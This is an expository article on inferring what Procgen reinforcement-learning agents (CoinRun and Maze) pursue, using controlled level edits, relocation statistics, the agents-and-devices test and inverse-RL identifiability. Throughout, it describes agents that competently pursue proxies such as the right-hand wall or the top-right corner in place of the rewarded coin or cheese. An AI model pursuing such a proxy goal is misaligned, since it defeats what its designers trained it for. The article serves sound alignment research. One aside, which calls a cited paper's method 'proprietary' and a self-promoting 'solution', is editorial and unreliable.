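# Inferring what Procgen agents pursue from controlled level edits and behavioural statistics

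## Procgen levels and the agents trained on them

Procgen is a suite of sixteen small video games that OpenAI published in 2019 for research on reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The games generate their levels algorithmically, so the supply is practically endless, and researchers can alter a level by, for example, moving a coin or a piece of cheese, or removing a wall. A controlled level edit changes one feature of a level and holds the other relevant features fixed. Researchers have compared what a trained agent does before and after such edits, and gathered statistics on its choices over thousands of levels, to try to infer what it is pursuing, which may differ from what earned reward in training.

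Much of the evidence comes from a neural network trained to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, always placing the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran the trained network in mazes with the cheese anywhere. They show four examples. In two, the mouse ignores the cheese and continues to the top-right corner, and in the other two it goes to the cheese. Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues (2023), in the forum post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describe a maze where the mouse heads for the corner even when it is only three squares north of the cheese. Since the same network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner,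 neither destination alone describes its behaviour, and it would be right to call the choice random only if nothing about the maze predicted it.

### How Procgen makes a level

The game generates each level from a seed, a whole number that initialises its random-number generator, so the same seed always yields the same level. According to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a different seed can change the layout, colours, textures and starting positions. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the suite. Its generators vary the levels as much as each game's design allows, and Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of the levels are solvable.

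A seed also lets an experimenter recreate exactly the same level as often as she likes. The rules of all sixteen games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The agent's actions can still vary, because its policy is a trained network that turns an image of the game into probabilities over actions. Each run of the policy through a level, called a rollout, samples actions from those probabilities, so two rollouts in the same level can differ. Once enough rollouts have averaged out that chance, any remaining difference between a level and its edited copy must come from the edit. A new seed changes the walls, the size of the maze, the colours and the position of the cheese all at once. Comparisons across seeds can therefore show what goes along with a choice, but showing what changes the choice requires an edit within a seed.

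The large supply of levels also keeps agents from relying on memory. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) measured this on CoinRun, the first of the Procgen games. An agent trained on only 100 levels solved 99% of those levels and 67% of levels it had never seen. With 16,000 training levels, the figures were 98.0% and 97.8%. Agents needed more levels in a simple maze game where they could see only the squares around them. There, the gap between training and unseen levels shrank from 24 percentage points with 1,000 training levels to about one point with 64,000. This matters for inferring goals because an agent that has only memorised sequences of moves will flounder in an edited level, and its behaviour there won't reveal what it was pursuing.

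### CoinRun and Maze

CoinRun is a platform game. The player's character starts at the far left and has to reach a single coin, past saws, chasms and enemies that pace back and forth, any of which kills it. The only reward comes from collecting the coin. The level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. The generator varies the number and type of the platform sections, the crates and the obstacles, but in the standard game it always places the coin at the far right. At each step the network receives a 64×64-pixel colour image centred on the character, so unless the level is very short, the coin comes into view late.

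In Maze, the player is a mouse, and a single piece of cheese is the only source of reward. The mouse starts at the bottom left and moves up, down, left or right. The game uses a 25×25 grid, but the mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25. Walls fill the rest of the grid, so a 3×3 maze sits in the middle with eleven squares of wall on every side. The network receives the whole grid, including the padding, as one 64×64 image, so each square is about two and a half pixels across. Unlike the coin in CoinRun, the cheese is in the image from the first step, so being off screen can't explain why an agent passes it by.

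The layout comes from Kruskal's algorithm, a 1956 method for connecting a set of points without redundant links. To make a maze, the algorithm starts with every cell walled off from its neighbours, goes through the walls between cells in random order, and removes a wall only if the cells on either side are not yet connected. Every open square ends up connected to every other, and there are no loops because removing a wall creates a loop only when the cells on either side are already connected. Exactly one shortest path therefore joins any two squares, and the number of steps on it is the path distance between them.

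Because these mazes have no loops, it is much easier to infer a mouse's goal from its route. In a maze with loops, a mouse that turned away from the cheese might be taking another route to it. Here, a mouse that leaves the path to the cheese has to retrace its steps to get it. So at the decision square, Mini and colleagues' term for the square where the paths to the cheese and to the corner (from here on, the top-right reachable square) divide, a single step already favours one over the other.

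All Procgen games share a set of fifteen actions, so the maze network has fifteen outputs, even though the mouse can only step in one of four directions or stay put. Several outputs therefore produce the same move, and Turner and colleagues add up their probabilities to get the probability of that move.

### Reward, discounting, actor and critic

Training adjusts the network's weights so that its actions bring in more reward, with later reward counting for less. If the discount factor is γ, a reward that arrives after t steps counts for γᵗ times its face value. Langosco and colleagues set γ to 0.999 and the reward for the coin at 10, and the cheese likewise brings 10. Since each game pays out only once per level, the whole discounted return for a success after t steps is

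10 × 0.999ᵗ,

which comes to about 9.5 after 50 steps and 6.1 after 500. Those two figures roughly span CoinRun: in their paper on that game, Cobbe and colleagues chose 0.999 because an optimal player needs between 50 and 500 steps for a level.

In a maze, the smallest possible t is the path distance to the cheese. An agent that only maximised discounted reward would therefore take account of how far the mouse has to walk. As Mini and colleagues point out, it would generally have no use for the Euclidean distance, which ignores walls. The discount is also mild over these distances. Cheese 20 steps away is worth 9.8, and cheese 60 steps away is worth 9.4.

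The agents were trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the discounted future reward from the same image. Training makes an action more probable in similar situations if it turns out better than the critic's estimate, and less probable if it turns out worse. PPO limits how far each update can shift these probabilities. A small bonus for spreading out the probabilities makes the actor more likely to keep trying different actions. In these agents, the actor and critic are separate output networks on top of one shared convolutional network, the standard type for images.

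After training, the actor alone determines the agent's moves. The critic still produces value estimates that researchers can study, but these don't affect where the agent goes, so the estimates and the behaviour can point to different goals. The reward doesn't directly affect the moves either, because it is not an input to the network. Moving it in a test level affects the agent only by changing the image.

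### The agents

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, at the harder of Procgen's two difficulty settings. They removed the recurrent parts from the standard design and gave the network one image at a time, so the agents have no memory and their action probabilities depend only on the current image. One can therefore record the maze agent's entire behaviour in a given maze by placing the mouse on each free square in turn and noting the probabilities. Mini and colleagues draw these records as maps, with an arrow on each square for the net direction of movement.

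The CoinRun agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. These levels are much like the ordinary game, which also puts the coin at the far right. The test levels differ from it because the coin can be in any accessible place. In Maze, the training levels are the ones that differ from the standard game, which places the cheese at random. Langosco and colleagues restricted the cheese's position for training, and their test levels are ordinary Procgen mazes.

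The maze networks' training levels tied the cheese to the top-right corner to different degrees. Mini and colleagues count fifteen networks, one for each n from 1 to 15, where network n trained with the cheese on a random free square among the top-right n×n squares. (Langosco and colleagues give the range of sizes as 1 to 16.) For n = 1 the cheese was always in the corner, so no training level could distinguish going to the cheese from going to the corner. The network for n = 5 is the 5×5 maze agent, the mouse in the puzzle above, with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Its training levels were less one-sided. In a large maze, heading for the corner brings the mouse near the cheese, but it must then use the cheese's position to choose the last few moves. In a maze of 5×5 or smaller, the cheese can be on any free square, so the corner is a poor guide to it. One would expect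 this training to leave some attraction to both, but one couldn't tell from the set-up how the two combine when they conflict. Too little training is unlikely to explain the mixed behaviour, and Turner and colleagues expressly reject that explanation.

### Goal misgeneralization

A proxy is a feature that correlates with reward in training but may not in a test. The right-hand end of the level is a proxy for the coin, and the corner is a proxy for the cheese. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in new conditions competently pursues something other than what the training reward was for. Langosco and colleagues call the training reward function R the intended objective, and the different reward function R′ that the agent now appears to optimise its behavioural objective. They regard two preconditions as necessary but far from sufficient: the training levels must be diverse enough to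 teach robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with reward in training but much less, or negatively, in the test.

Their formal version compares two explanations of a path τ through a level. One is that a goal-directed system produced it. The probability of τ on this hypothesis, p_agent(τ), is an average over many candidate reward functions, each weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. The rival hypothesis is that τ came from a "device", a rule for reacting to observations that nobody has optimised for anything, and p_device(τ) averages over such rules in the same way. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the test is low and p_agent(τ) exceeds p_device(τ) on average over the paths it takes. The same apparatus ranks the candidate goals by Bayes' rule:

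P(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) × P(R).

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and they do not attempt it for the Procgen agents. They propose a plausible behavioural objective for each agent and allow that others might fit as well. The formula still shows why training levels cannot settle the question. When the coin is at the right-hand end, "get the coin" and "go right" predict the same path, so p(τ | R) is the same for both, and no number of successful runs would change their relative plausibility. A well-chosen edit creates a level in which the candidates predict different behaviour, so that the agent's behaviour there can change it.

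A black-box experiment of this kind uses only the levels shown to the agent and the actions it takes, while internal analysis measures or changes the network's activations or value estimates. Black-box experiments take little effort and need no theory of how the network works. But they depend heavily on the experimenter's list of things the agent might pursue, since an edit that separates the coin from the right-hand end of the level may not separate that end from the wall there. For the 5×5 maze agent, a list of only the cheese and the corner is too short, because Mini and colleagues note mazes in which the mouse goes to neither. Which observations would justify saying that an agent pursues the coin, the corner, or something else?

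## Moving the coin or the cheese, and telling a different goal from a lack of skill

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, gave a formal definition of the levels that can tell a proxy from the true goal. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

argmax V_proxy(π) ⊆ argmax V_true(π),

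where V is the expected discounted return of policy π in that level. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. Moving the mouse's starting square doesn't change that. Moving the cheese usually does.

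### What an edit holds fixed

A controlled level edit should change only one relevant feature, but this is hard to achieve. Moving the coin in CoinRun also takes it away from the end of the level, so the agent may reach an end wall with no coin beside it, a situation it never saw in training. Moving the cheese usually changes both its path distance and its Euclidean distance from the mouse. Editing the walls of a Procgen maze is even more disruptive. Since the maze has no loops, a new wall across a corridor cuts off everything behind it, and removing a wall can create a second route.

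How much stays fixed also depends on the comparison. With random relocation, the experimenter generates many levels, puts the coin or the cheese in a random place in each, and compares the average result with the average in ordinary levels. The levels are not matched in pairs, so only the generator's distribution of layouts, sizes and hazards stays the same. The comparison can therefore show that relocation lowered the average, but not which positions were responsible.

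Abdel Sadek and colleagues built 122 mazes with the same walls and starting square but the cheese in different places, and recorded each policy's average return in every maze. Some policies did badly when the cheese was in certain positions, although they coped with others. An average over random mazes would have hidden these blind spots. But the results cover only one wall layout and one training run per method, so the blind spots may be in different places for other layouts or runs.

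An experimenter can also edit a level by hand to test a specific question, as Langosco and colleagues did when they made CoinRun's end wall passable. The rest of the level stays fixed, and she can build situations that random relocation would never produce. She may have picked an unusual level, though, so she needs to repeat the edit in many levels before generalising.

### Deaths, accidents and the invisible coin

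For the CoinRun relocation test, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents that differed in how often their training levels had the coin in a random accessible place, then tested them on levels where it was always placed randomly. An agent that misses the coin may have gone competently to the end of the level, or it may have fallen into a chasm on the way. Only the first suggests a different goal, so the researchers recorded goal misgeneralization when the agent missed the coin but reached the end, and a capability failure when it died or got stuck before reaching either.

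But they measured capability failures on the training levels and goal misgeneralization on levels where the coin had been moved. The same generator places the hazards in both, so an agent that survives in one should mostly survive in the other, though this measure would miss an agent that got into trouble only when the coin was somewhere new. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked for skill in the test mazes themselves by scoring each policy on the proxy as well as on the cheese. Policies that did badly at reaching the cheese did well at reaching the corner, so they could still navigate those mazes.

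Successes are ambiguous too, because an agent running to the right may bump into the coin by accident, which counts as a success. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent that ignored the coin would collect it anyway.

An invented example shows why the raw collection rate misleads without this baseline. Suppose that an agent collects the coin in 550 of 1,000 relocated levels, dies or gets stuck in 100, and reaches the end without the coin in 350. Its collection rate of 55% looks like a moderate interest in coins. Now suppose that the same agent goes through the same levels with the coin invisible, and still touches the coin's position in 530 of them. Seeing the coin made a difference in only 20 of the 470 levels where luck would not have been enough, or about 4%. If most of the coins had been on high ledges, the agent might have touched only 100 of the invisible ones.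 The same 55% would then mean that it went out of its way for 450 of the remaining 900 coins, which is half of them. With a collection rate c and a baseline b, this share is

(c − b) / (1 − b),

assuming that an agent that sees the coin still picks up every coin it would have hit without seeing it.

When the visible coin was moved, the agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level generally ignored it and continued to the end. But it missed the coin less often than expected from the invisible-coin baseline.

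### Some attraction to coins, or better avoidance of hazards

The agent may be weakly attracted to coins, even though it usually runs past them. Or it may avoid hazards better than whatever the baseline represents. A character that dies at the first saw can't bump into a coin further along, so better survival alone would raise the number of coins it collects by accident.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found a gap in the same direction in *CoinRun* when they retrained the standard agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. Their baseline, a script that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down, collected it in 55.50%. By the formula above, the trained agent got about 8% of the coins that the script missed. The difference of 3.63 percentage points is unlikely to be due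 to chance, since the standard error of each rate over 50,000 levels is about 0.2 points.

However, the script isn't drawn to coins and can't avoid hazards, and either difference from the agent could explain the gap. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's ability to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck could plausibly account for all of it. They show a level where the agent has gone past the coin and keeps jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin behind it. This shows that the agent can ignore a visible coin, but one level can't rule out a weak attraction in others. They wrote the paper to present their own proprietary method, ACE, as the solution to this agent's failure.

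A better baseline is the same agent with the coin made invisible, because its skill with hazards is then the same in both conditions. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *Goal Misgeneralization* on their own replication of the CoinRun agent. Its average reward was nearly the same whether or not it could see the coin. They infer that it got its coins by running into them by chance, which supports hazard avoidance as the explanation for the gap that Armstrong's team found. However, the replication used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, so the original agent could still have been weakly attracted to the coin.

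The way goal misgeneralization was counted could also contribute to the original gap. Langosco's team count it only when the agent reaches the end, so deaths in the relocated levels lower the rate even if the agent has no interest in coins. The comparison is fair only if the baseline treats deaths in the same way. We also can't take 3.63 points as the size of the original gap, because Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the original one and that a member of Langosco's team confirmed that the baseline was different.

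We also need to know whether the agent could have collected the coins if it had been after them, since running safely to the right doesn't prove that it could climb to a ledge. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model is capable of the intended task in the test setting. They provisionally call a model capable if it would need only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch.

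The ACE experiment offers some indirect evidence on this. ACE used observations of an agent in 50 levels where the coin had been moved, with no reward information from those levels, to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right and one for getting the coin. With the coin function selected, 100,000 more steps of training raised the collection rate to 71.70%, compared with 200 million steps in the original training. So little retraining would hardly have been enough to teach an agent to run, jump and dodge from scratch, so much of the necessary skill was probably there already. But the retrained agent still failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, so the standard agent's goal may not explain all of its misses.

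### How much variety the training levels need

If agents misgeneralize because "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in training, adding some levels that separate the two should help. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and that doing so in more levels reduced it further.

Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of positions where the coin could appear. In each training level, they placed it uniformly at random within a stretch that ended at the right-hand edge. Agents trained with coins across the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere in the level. The coin was never far from the end during their training, but it was short of the end in most levels, so far more than 2% of them were distinguishing levels.

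The maze results were less encouraging. Langosco and colleagues trained networks with the cheese in top-right regions of different sizes (Mini and colleagues later ran regressions on these networks). Networks trained with larger regions did better in ordinary mazes, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner was by then an imperfect guide to the cheese.

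A small spread is enough in CoinRun but not in Maze, perhaps partly because the CoinRun test is easier to pass. The character starts at the far left, so every coin is to its right. An agent that runs right and turns aside for any coin it sees would do well wherever the coin was. In Maze, a mouse that heads for the corner and turns aside for any nearby cheese would fail whenever the path to the cheese branched off early. An agent could therefore pass the CoinRun test and still have some tendency to run right.

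The images may also matter. CoinRun's view moves with the character, so a coin in the middle of the level looks much like one near the end. The maze network's view is fixed and covers the whole grid, and in large mazes the cheese never appeared at the bottom left of the image during training. The two teams also used different training algorithms and networks. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so any explanation of the contrast is a guess.

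Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied more systematically how large a share of training levels must be distinguishing levels. They built three maze games modelled on the earlier ones, with a 13×13 grid and randomly scattered walls, and varied the share, α, from 0.001% to 10%. They also trained some agents without distinguishing levels and others on distinguishing levels alone. In the first game, the cheese was in the top-left corner in ordinary levels and could be anywhere in distinguishing ones. In the second, a dish lay under the cheese in ordinary levels and apart from it in distinguishing ones. In the third, the mouse collected keys but earned reward only for opening chests, so it might learn to value the keys themselves.

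With standard training on a fixed mixture, agents needed about 10% distinguishing levels to generalise properly in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. So the 2% from CoinRun isn't a general threshold. It may not be the lowest share that works in CoinRun either, since the original experiment didn't include anything smaller.

A few distinguishing levels may not be enough to rule out a policy that always pursues the proxy. Suppose all returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the levels are distinguishing. The policy loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops once a policy is within ε of the best possible average, and α ≤ ε, this policy is good enough to pass. This proves only that training could end with such a policy. Whether it does depends on what is easier for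 the network to learn.

The dish game is an example of that dependence. In the main experiments, the network's input marked the cheese in one layer and the dish in six identical layers, to make the dish more prominent. When the researchers cut the six layers to one, standard training became fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. Longer training helped less. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps, but with lower shares they did not match most of the alternative methods even after 1.5 billion steps.

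Those methods choose training levels by regret, the shortfall between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets:

regret(π) = max V − V(π).

A mouse that goes to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere has high regret, so a program that searches for high-regret levels will tend to find the distinguishing levels and show them to the agent more often. The ideal version, minimax regret, picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all mixtures of levels. Since the policy sees the whole maze, some policy has zero regret in every level. Any policy within ε of this ideal therefore has an average return at most ε below the best possible in any mixture of levels, including the test levels.

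In practice, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly in the corner game when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, while standard training failed. The most robust method made altered copies of high-regret levels and calculated the best possible return exactly. It still generalised correctly at every nonzero share the team tried, down to one level in 100,000. But that calculation used knowledge of the particular game that usually isn't available. When the same method estimated the best return from experience instead, it did worse than standard training in the key game.

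The same team ran a version closer to the original maze sweep, in which the distinguishing levels placed the cheese only in a limited region around the corner. Standard training did badly in unrestricted mazes for every region size, while the regret-based methods sometimes succeeded. This fits the earlier finding that agents trained with cheese near the corner don't easily learn to look for it elsewhere, although here only a fraction of the training levels used the region.

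The order of training may matter as well as the mixture of levels. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on two goals in succession. When the goals shared a feature, the agents were drawn more strongly to that feature, and less strongly to the second goal's other feature, than they would have been otherwise. The percentage of distinguishing levels doesn't capture this effect of order.

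### The agents-and-devices test

Counting deaths and accidental coins separates skill from goals in a rough way. The formal definition of goal misgeneralization, which compares p_agent(τ) with p_device(τ), builds on a test that Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed for telling agents from devices by their behaviour alone. Written out, the two averages, or mixtures, are

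p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × P(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × P(d)

where R is a candidate reward function and d a candidate device. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ)).

Langosco and colleagues tried this in a 20×20 gridworld with four moves. Each candidate reward function gives a reward of 1 for being on a particular square, and all candidates have equal prior weight. To allow for mistakes, they assume that an agent takes the best step towards its square with probability 1 − ε and a random step otherwise, and they average over every ε from 0 to 1. A device's only input is the kind of square in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal), and it reacts by a fixed rule, with the same allowance for random steps.

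A rough calculation shows how strongly the agent mixture favours purposeful movement. Averaged over ε, an agent aiming for the final square would produce a direct 20-step path, with one best move at each step, with probability about 0.06. If 400 target squares are equally likely, that target contributes about 0.06/400, or 1 in 6,300, to the path's probability under the agent mixture. Purely random moves would produce the same path about once in a trillion attempts. Not knowing the target in advance lowers the agent mixture's probability by a factor of 400, but predicting each step raises it by far more.

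Langosco's team generated four types of path. Smaller values of −log p mean that an explanation makes the path more probable.

| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | P(agent given the path) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct route to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, but direct route to its old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves from a new start, unless the path meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
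| Direct route to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test classifies the random moves as a failure of capability. It correctly gives the same probability to a mouse-like agent that goes to the goal's old position and to one that finds the moved goal, since both head purposefully for a square. The reward distinguishes them, because it is low only for the agent that goes to the old position.

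These results check the formula but provide little evidence about trained networks, because the researchers scripted the paths to represent the categories the test was supposed to recognise. The devices were also very limited. A device with access to its own position on the grid could follow a direct route to a fixed square without optimising anything, and the outcome would then depend more on the prior weight given to such devices.

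The calculation is manageable in the gridworld, which has at most 400 target squares and a best route to each that is easy to find, but not in games that the agent sees as images. In CoinRun, a reward function could depend on the coin, the walls, the enemies, the direction of travel or any combination of these, and there is no obvious way to assign the prior weights. Calculating p(τ | R) could mean training a new agent for every candidate R. Each of Langosco and colleagues' training runs took roughly 30 GPU hours, so even 400 candidates would need about 12,000. The device mixture is no easier to calculate, because it would have to average over rules that assign one of fifteen actions to every possible 64×64 colour image.

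The two explanations are also hard to tell apart in CoinRun. The always-right script that Armstrong used as a baseline is clearly a device, yet it collects nearly as many relocated coins as the trained agent. The trained agent's path could look more like optimisation or more like a slightly better rule for running and jumping, depending on which rules the device mixture included and which goals were listed. The gridworld's list contains only squares to reach, so an agent whose goal was to keep moving right would appear to be aiming for whichever square it stopped on.

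## Edits that separate goals which a moved coin cannot separate

An agent that runs past a relocated coin and ends up against the right-hand wall is probably not pursuing the coin, but it could be pursuing several other things. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, describes the CoinRun agent's proxy as reaching the far right end of the level in one passage and as simply moving right in another. The agent could also be heading for the wall itself, or for the place where the coin used to be. All of these goals predict much the same run wherever the coin is, so relocating it in more levels would not help distinguish them.

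### Which ambiguities an edit can remove

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Its basic difficulty is that many reward functions fit any one set of observations. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides this difficulty into two parts, only one of which experiments can resolve.

They call the stubborn part representational unidentifiability. Suppose that R gives the reward for being in each state. For any positive number α and any constant c, the reward function

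αR + c

leads to the same optimal behaviour as R in every environment. The two functions are the same preferences in different units, like a price in dollars and in cents. (In a game with levels that end, the constant is harmless only if the agent goes on receiving it afterwards. Otherwise it would pay to dawdle.) Amin and Singh also include the reward function that is the same everywhere. Any behaviour at all is optimal for an agent with that reward function, so no observation can rule it out.

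Experimental unidentifiability arises when the behaviour seen so far is optimal under two reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in some other environment. New levels can reduce this kind. Let K(E, π) be the set of reward functions for which policy π is optimal in environment E. After n experiments, the candidates still standing are

K(E₁, π₁) ∩ K(E₂, π₂) ∩ … ∩ K(Eₙ, πₙ).

Another experiment can't add to this set of candidate goals, and it removes a candidate only if that candidate predicts something other than what the agent does. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) likewise treats observation across several tasks as the remedy, since watching an agent in a single task never resolves the ambiguity.

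An invented table for CoinRun shows why the choice of edit matters. The third hypothesis concerns a position in the level, regardless of what is next to it.

| Edit | Agent keeps moving right | Agent seeks the end wall | Agent seeks the coin's old place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the coin to the middle | Runs to the wall | Runs to the wall | Runs to the wall |
| Make the end wall passable | Goes through the wall | Stays at the wall | Stays at the wall |
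| Move the end wall ten squares to the right | Runs to the wall's new position | Runs to the wall's new position | Stops ten squares short |

Moving the coin does not distinguish between agents that keep moving right, seek the wall, or seek a fixed place. Making the wall passable identifies the agent that keeps moving right, and shifting the wall identifies the one that seeks a fixed place, so telling all three apart takes both edits. Seeking a fixed place would be hard for the actual CoinRun agent, which has a moving view and no memory, but much easier for a maze agent.

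Amin and Singh give an example that is close to the maze agents. An agent in a small grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, and pass through y when that costs no extra steps. The experimenter can find out by building walls. In one arrangement, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If it then stays where it is, choosing y at 4 steps over x at 11 implies that

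R(y) ≥ γ⁷ × R(x).

An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 would choose y if it were worth about 21% as much as x, but with the Procgen agents' discount factor of 0.999, y would have to be worth 99.3% as much. What we can infer about an agent's preferences from its choice therefore depends on how much it discounts.

In simulations on 10×10 grids, Amin and Singh made one square worth 10, five squares worth 1 and the rest worth nothing, and let the experimenter change only the walls. One program chose each new maze to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. An error of nearly 1 is large enough to miss one of the squares worth 1 completely. The best result from a single maze had an error above 5.

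The simulated agents always acted optimally, and the experimenter could see what they would do on every square. Trained networks make mistakes, and under the strict rule a single mistake would eliminate the right candidate goal. Experimenters working with trained networks therefore have to measure how often each candidate predicts the agent's choice, which takes many levels and some tolerance for error.

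### A wall that the agent can pass through

Langosco and colleagues carried out the second edit in the table on their trained CoinRun agent. If the agent had been seeking the wall, it should have stopped there or come back after overshooting. Instead, in all 114 cases where it reached the passable wall, it kept moving right and went through. The underlying rate at which it does this is very likely above 97%, at least for this agent and this kind of level.

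That is strong evidence against the agent aiming to be at the wall, or at the coin's usual place just in front of it, even though the critic gave its highest value estimates there. At least three explanations remain. The agent may keep moving right for as long as it can, it may be trying to reach the rightmost point of the level, or it may follow a rule for running and jumping to the right that serves no goal. A level where the only way forward first leads back to the left would help to separate these. An agent trying to reach the rightmost point would turn back to find the way round, whereas one that only moves right would stay pressed against the obstacle.

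The level is unusual, though, and I think the test is fairer to some versions of the wall hypothesis than to others.

In training, collecting the coin beside the wall ended the level, so the agent got no reward or penalty for what it did after reaching the wall. It could have learned to head for the wall without learning to stay there. Once it was through, the wall was behind it, a situation it had also never seen in training, so its failure to turn back is weak evidence. A better test of that version would start the character in the middle of a level, with the end wall on its left and open ground on its right. Its first few moves would then show which one it heads for, whatever it does on arrival.

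### Yellow things or lines

In the coin and cheese experiments, the rival goals included a position or a direction. Langosco and colleagues built another version of Maze to remove position from the choice. They replaced the cheese with a yellow line, placed it randomly in each training maze, and then tested the agent in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). The 2021 version of the paper reports the same preference for colour over shape, but describes the objects as a yellow gem in training and a yellow star and a red gem in the test.

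In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a problem with the test that seemed to show the agent had learned to seek yellow things. The game draws each level at 512×512 pixels and shrinks it to 64×64 for the network. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line completely in about half, but the gem in only about 20%.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the two disappearances are independent, the network sees only the gem in 40% of levels, both objects in 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. An agent with no preference, which went to whatever it could see and otherwise reached either object first equally often, would then get the gem in

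0.40 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 65%

of levels. The observed 89% is well above that, so the agent probably did prefer the gem, but the right comparison is with something like 65%, not 50%.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze without these problems. It was always 5×5 with no padding, and the objects had pure colours and stayed visible in the small image. It had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training took about 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million runs.

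They measured preference as the share of runs in which the agent reached a given object first, and measured capability separately as the average length of a run. A trained agent took about 4 steps and a randomly moving one about 96. Like the CoinRun researchers, who used an invisible coin, they allowed for the agent reaching an object by accident. An agent on its way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference.

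The first 100 agents trained on a yellow line, with the usual textured backgrounds, differed only in their random seed. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, which agrees with the original result, but several equally capable agents had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. With a blue line, some agents became much worse at reaching either object.

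Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that the networks don't detect yellow as a separate colour, which would explain why their preference for it depends so much on whether the alternative is red or green. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. A network can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green grid, and training doesn't favour either. If it uses the green grid, a red line on a black background is invisible to it, so it will go to the yellow gem whatever it has learned about shape. A green line is as bright as the gem in that grid, so shape could determine which one it goes to.

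To test this, they trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds. Roughly half preferred a green line to a red one and the rest preferred the red, though many had no strong preference. An agent's preference between the two lines explained 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line (R² = 0.56).

That leaves a good deal unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests it had learned something about shape as well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line against black, where only the red grid contains the line, and expected no misgeneralization. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly, and the researchers say they cannot explain why.

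Among 512 agents trained on a white line, only one capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The original 89% came from one trained network, so another seed could have given a different answer. Similarly, a statistic gathered over thousands of mazes can establish what the 5×5 maze agent does, but it can't show that another network with the same training would do it too.

The colour experiments also show that an edit can separate features that the experimenter considers distinct but the network doesn't represent separately. Changing a line from yellow to red removes it for a network that relies on the green grid, even though a person sees the same shape in a new colour. An edit that changed one grid at a time would be easier to interpret.

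### Spare keys

In the experiments so far, the proxy was a feature of the goal object or its surroundings, but it can also be a step on the way to the reward. Koch and colleagues adapted Heist, another Procgen game, into a maze with keys and chests. The agent picks up keys by reaching them, uses up one key to open each chest, and earns reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

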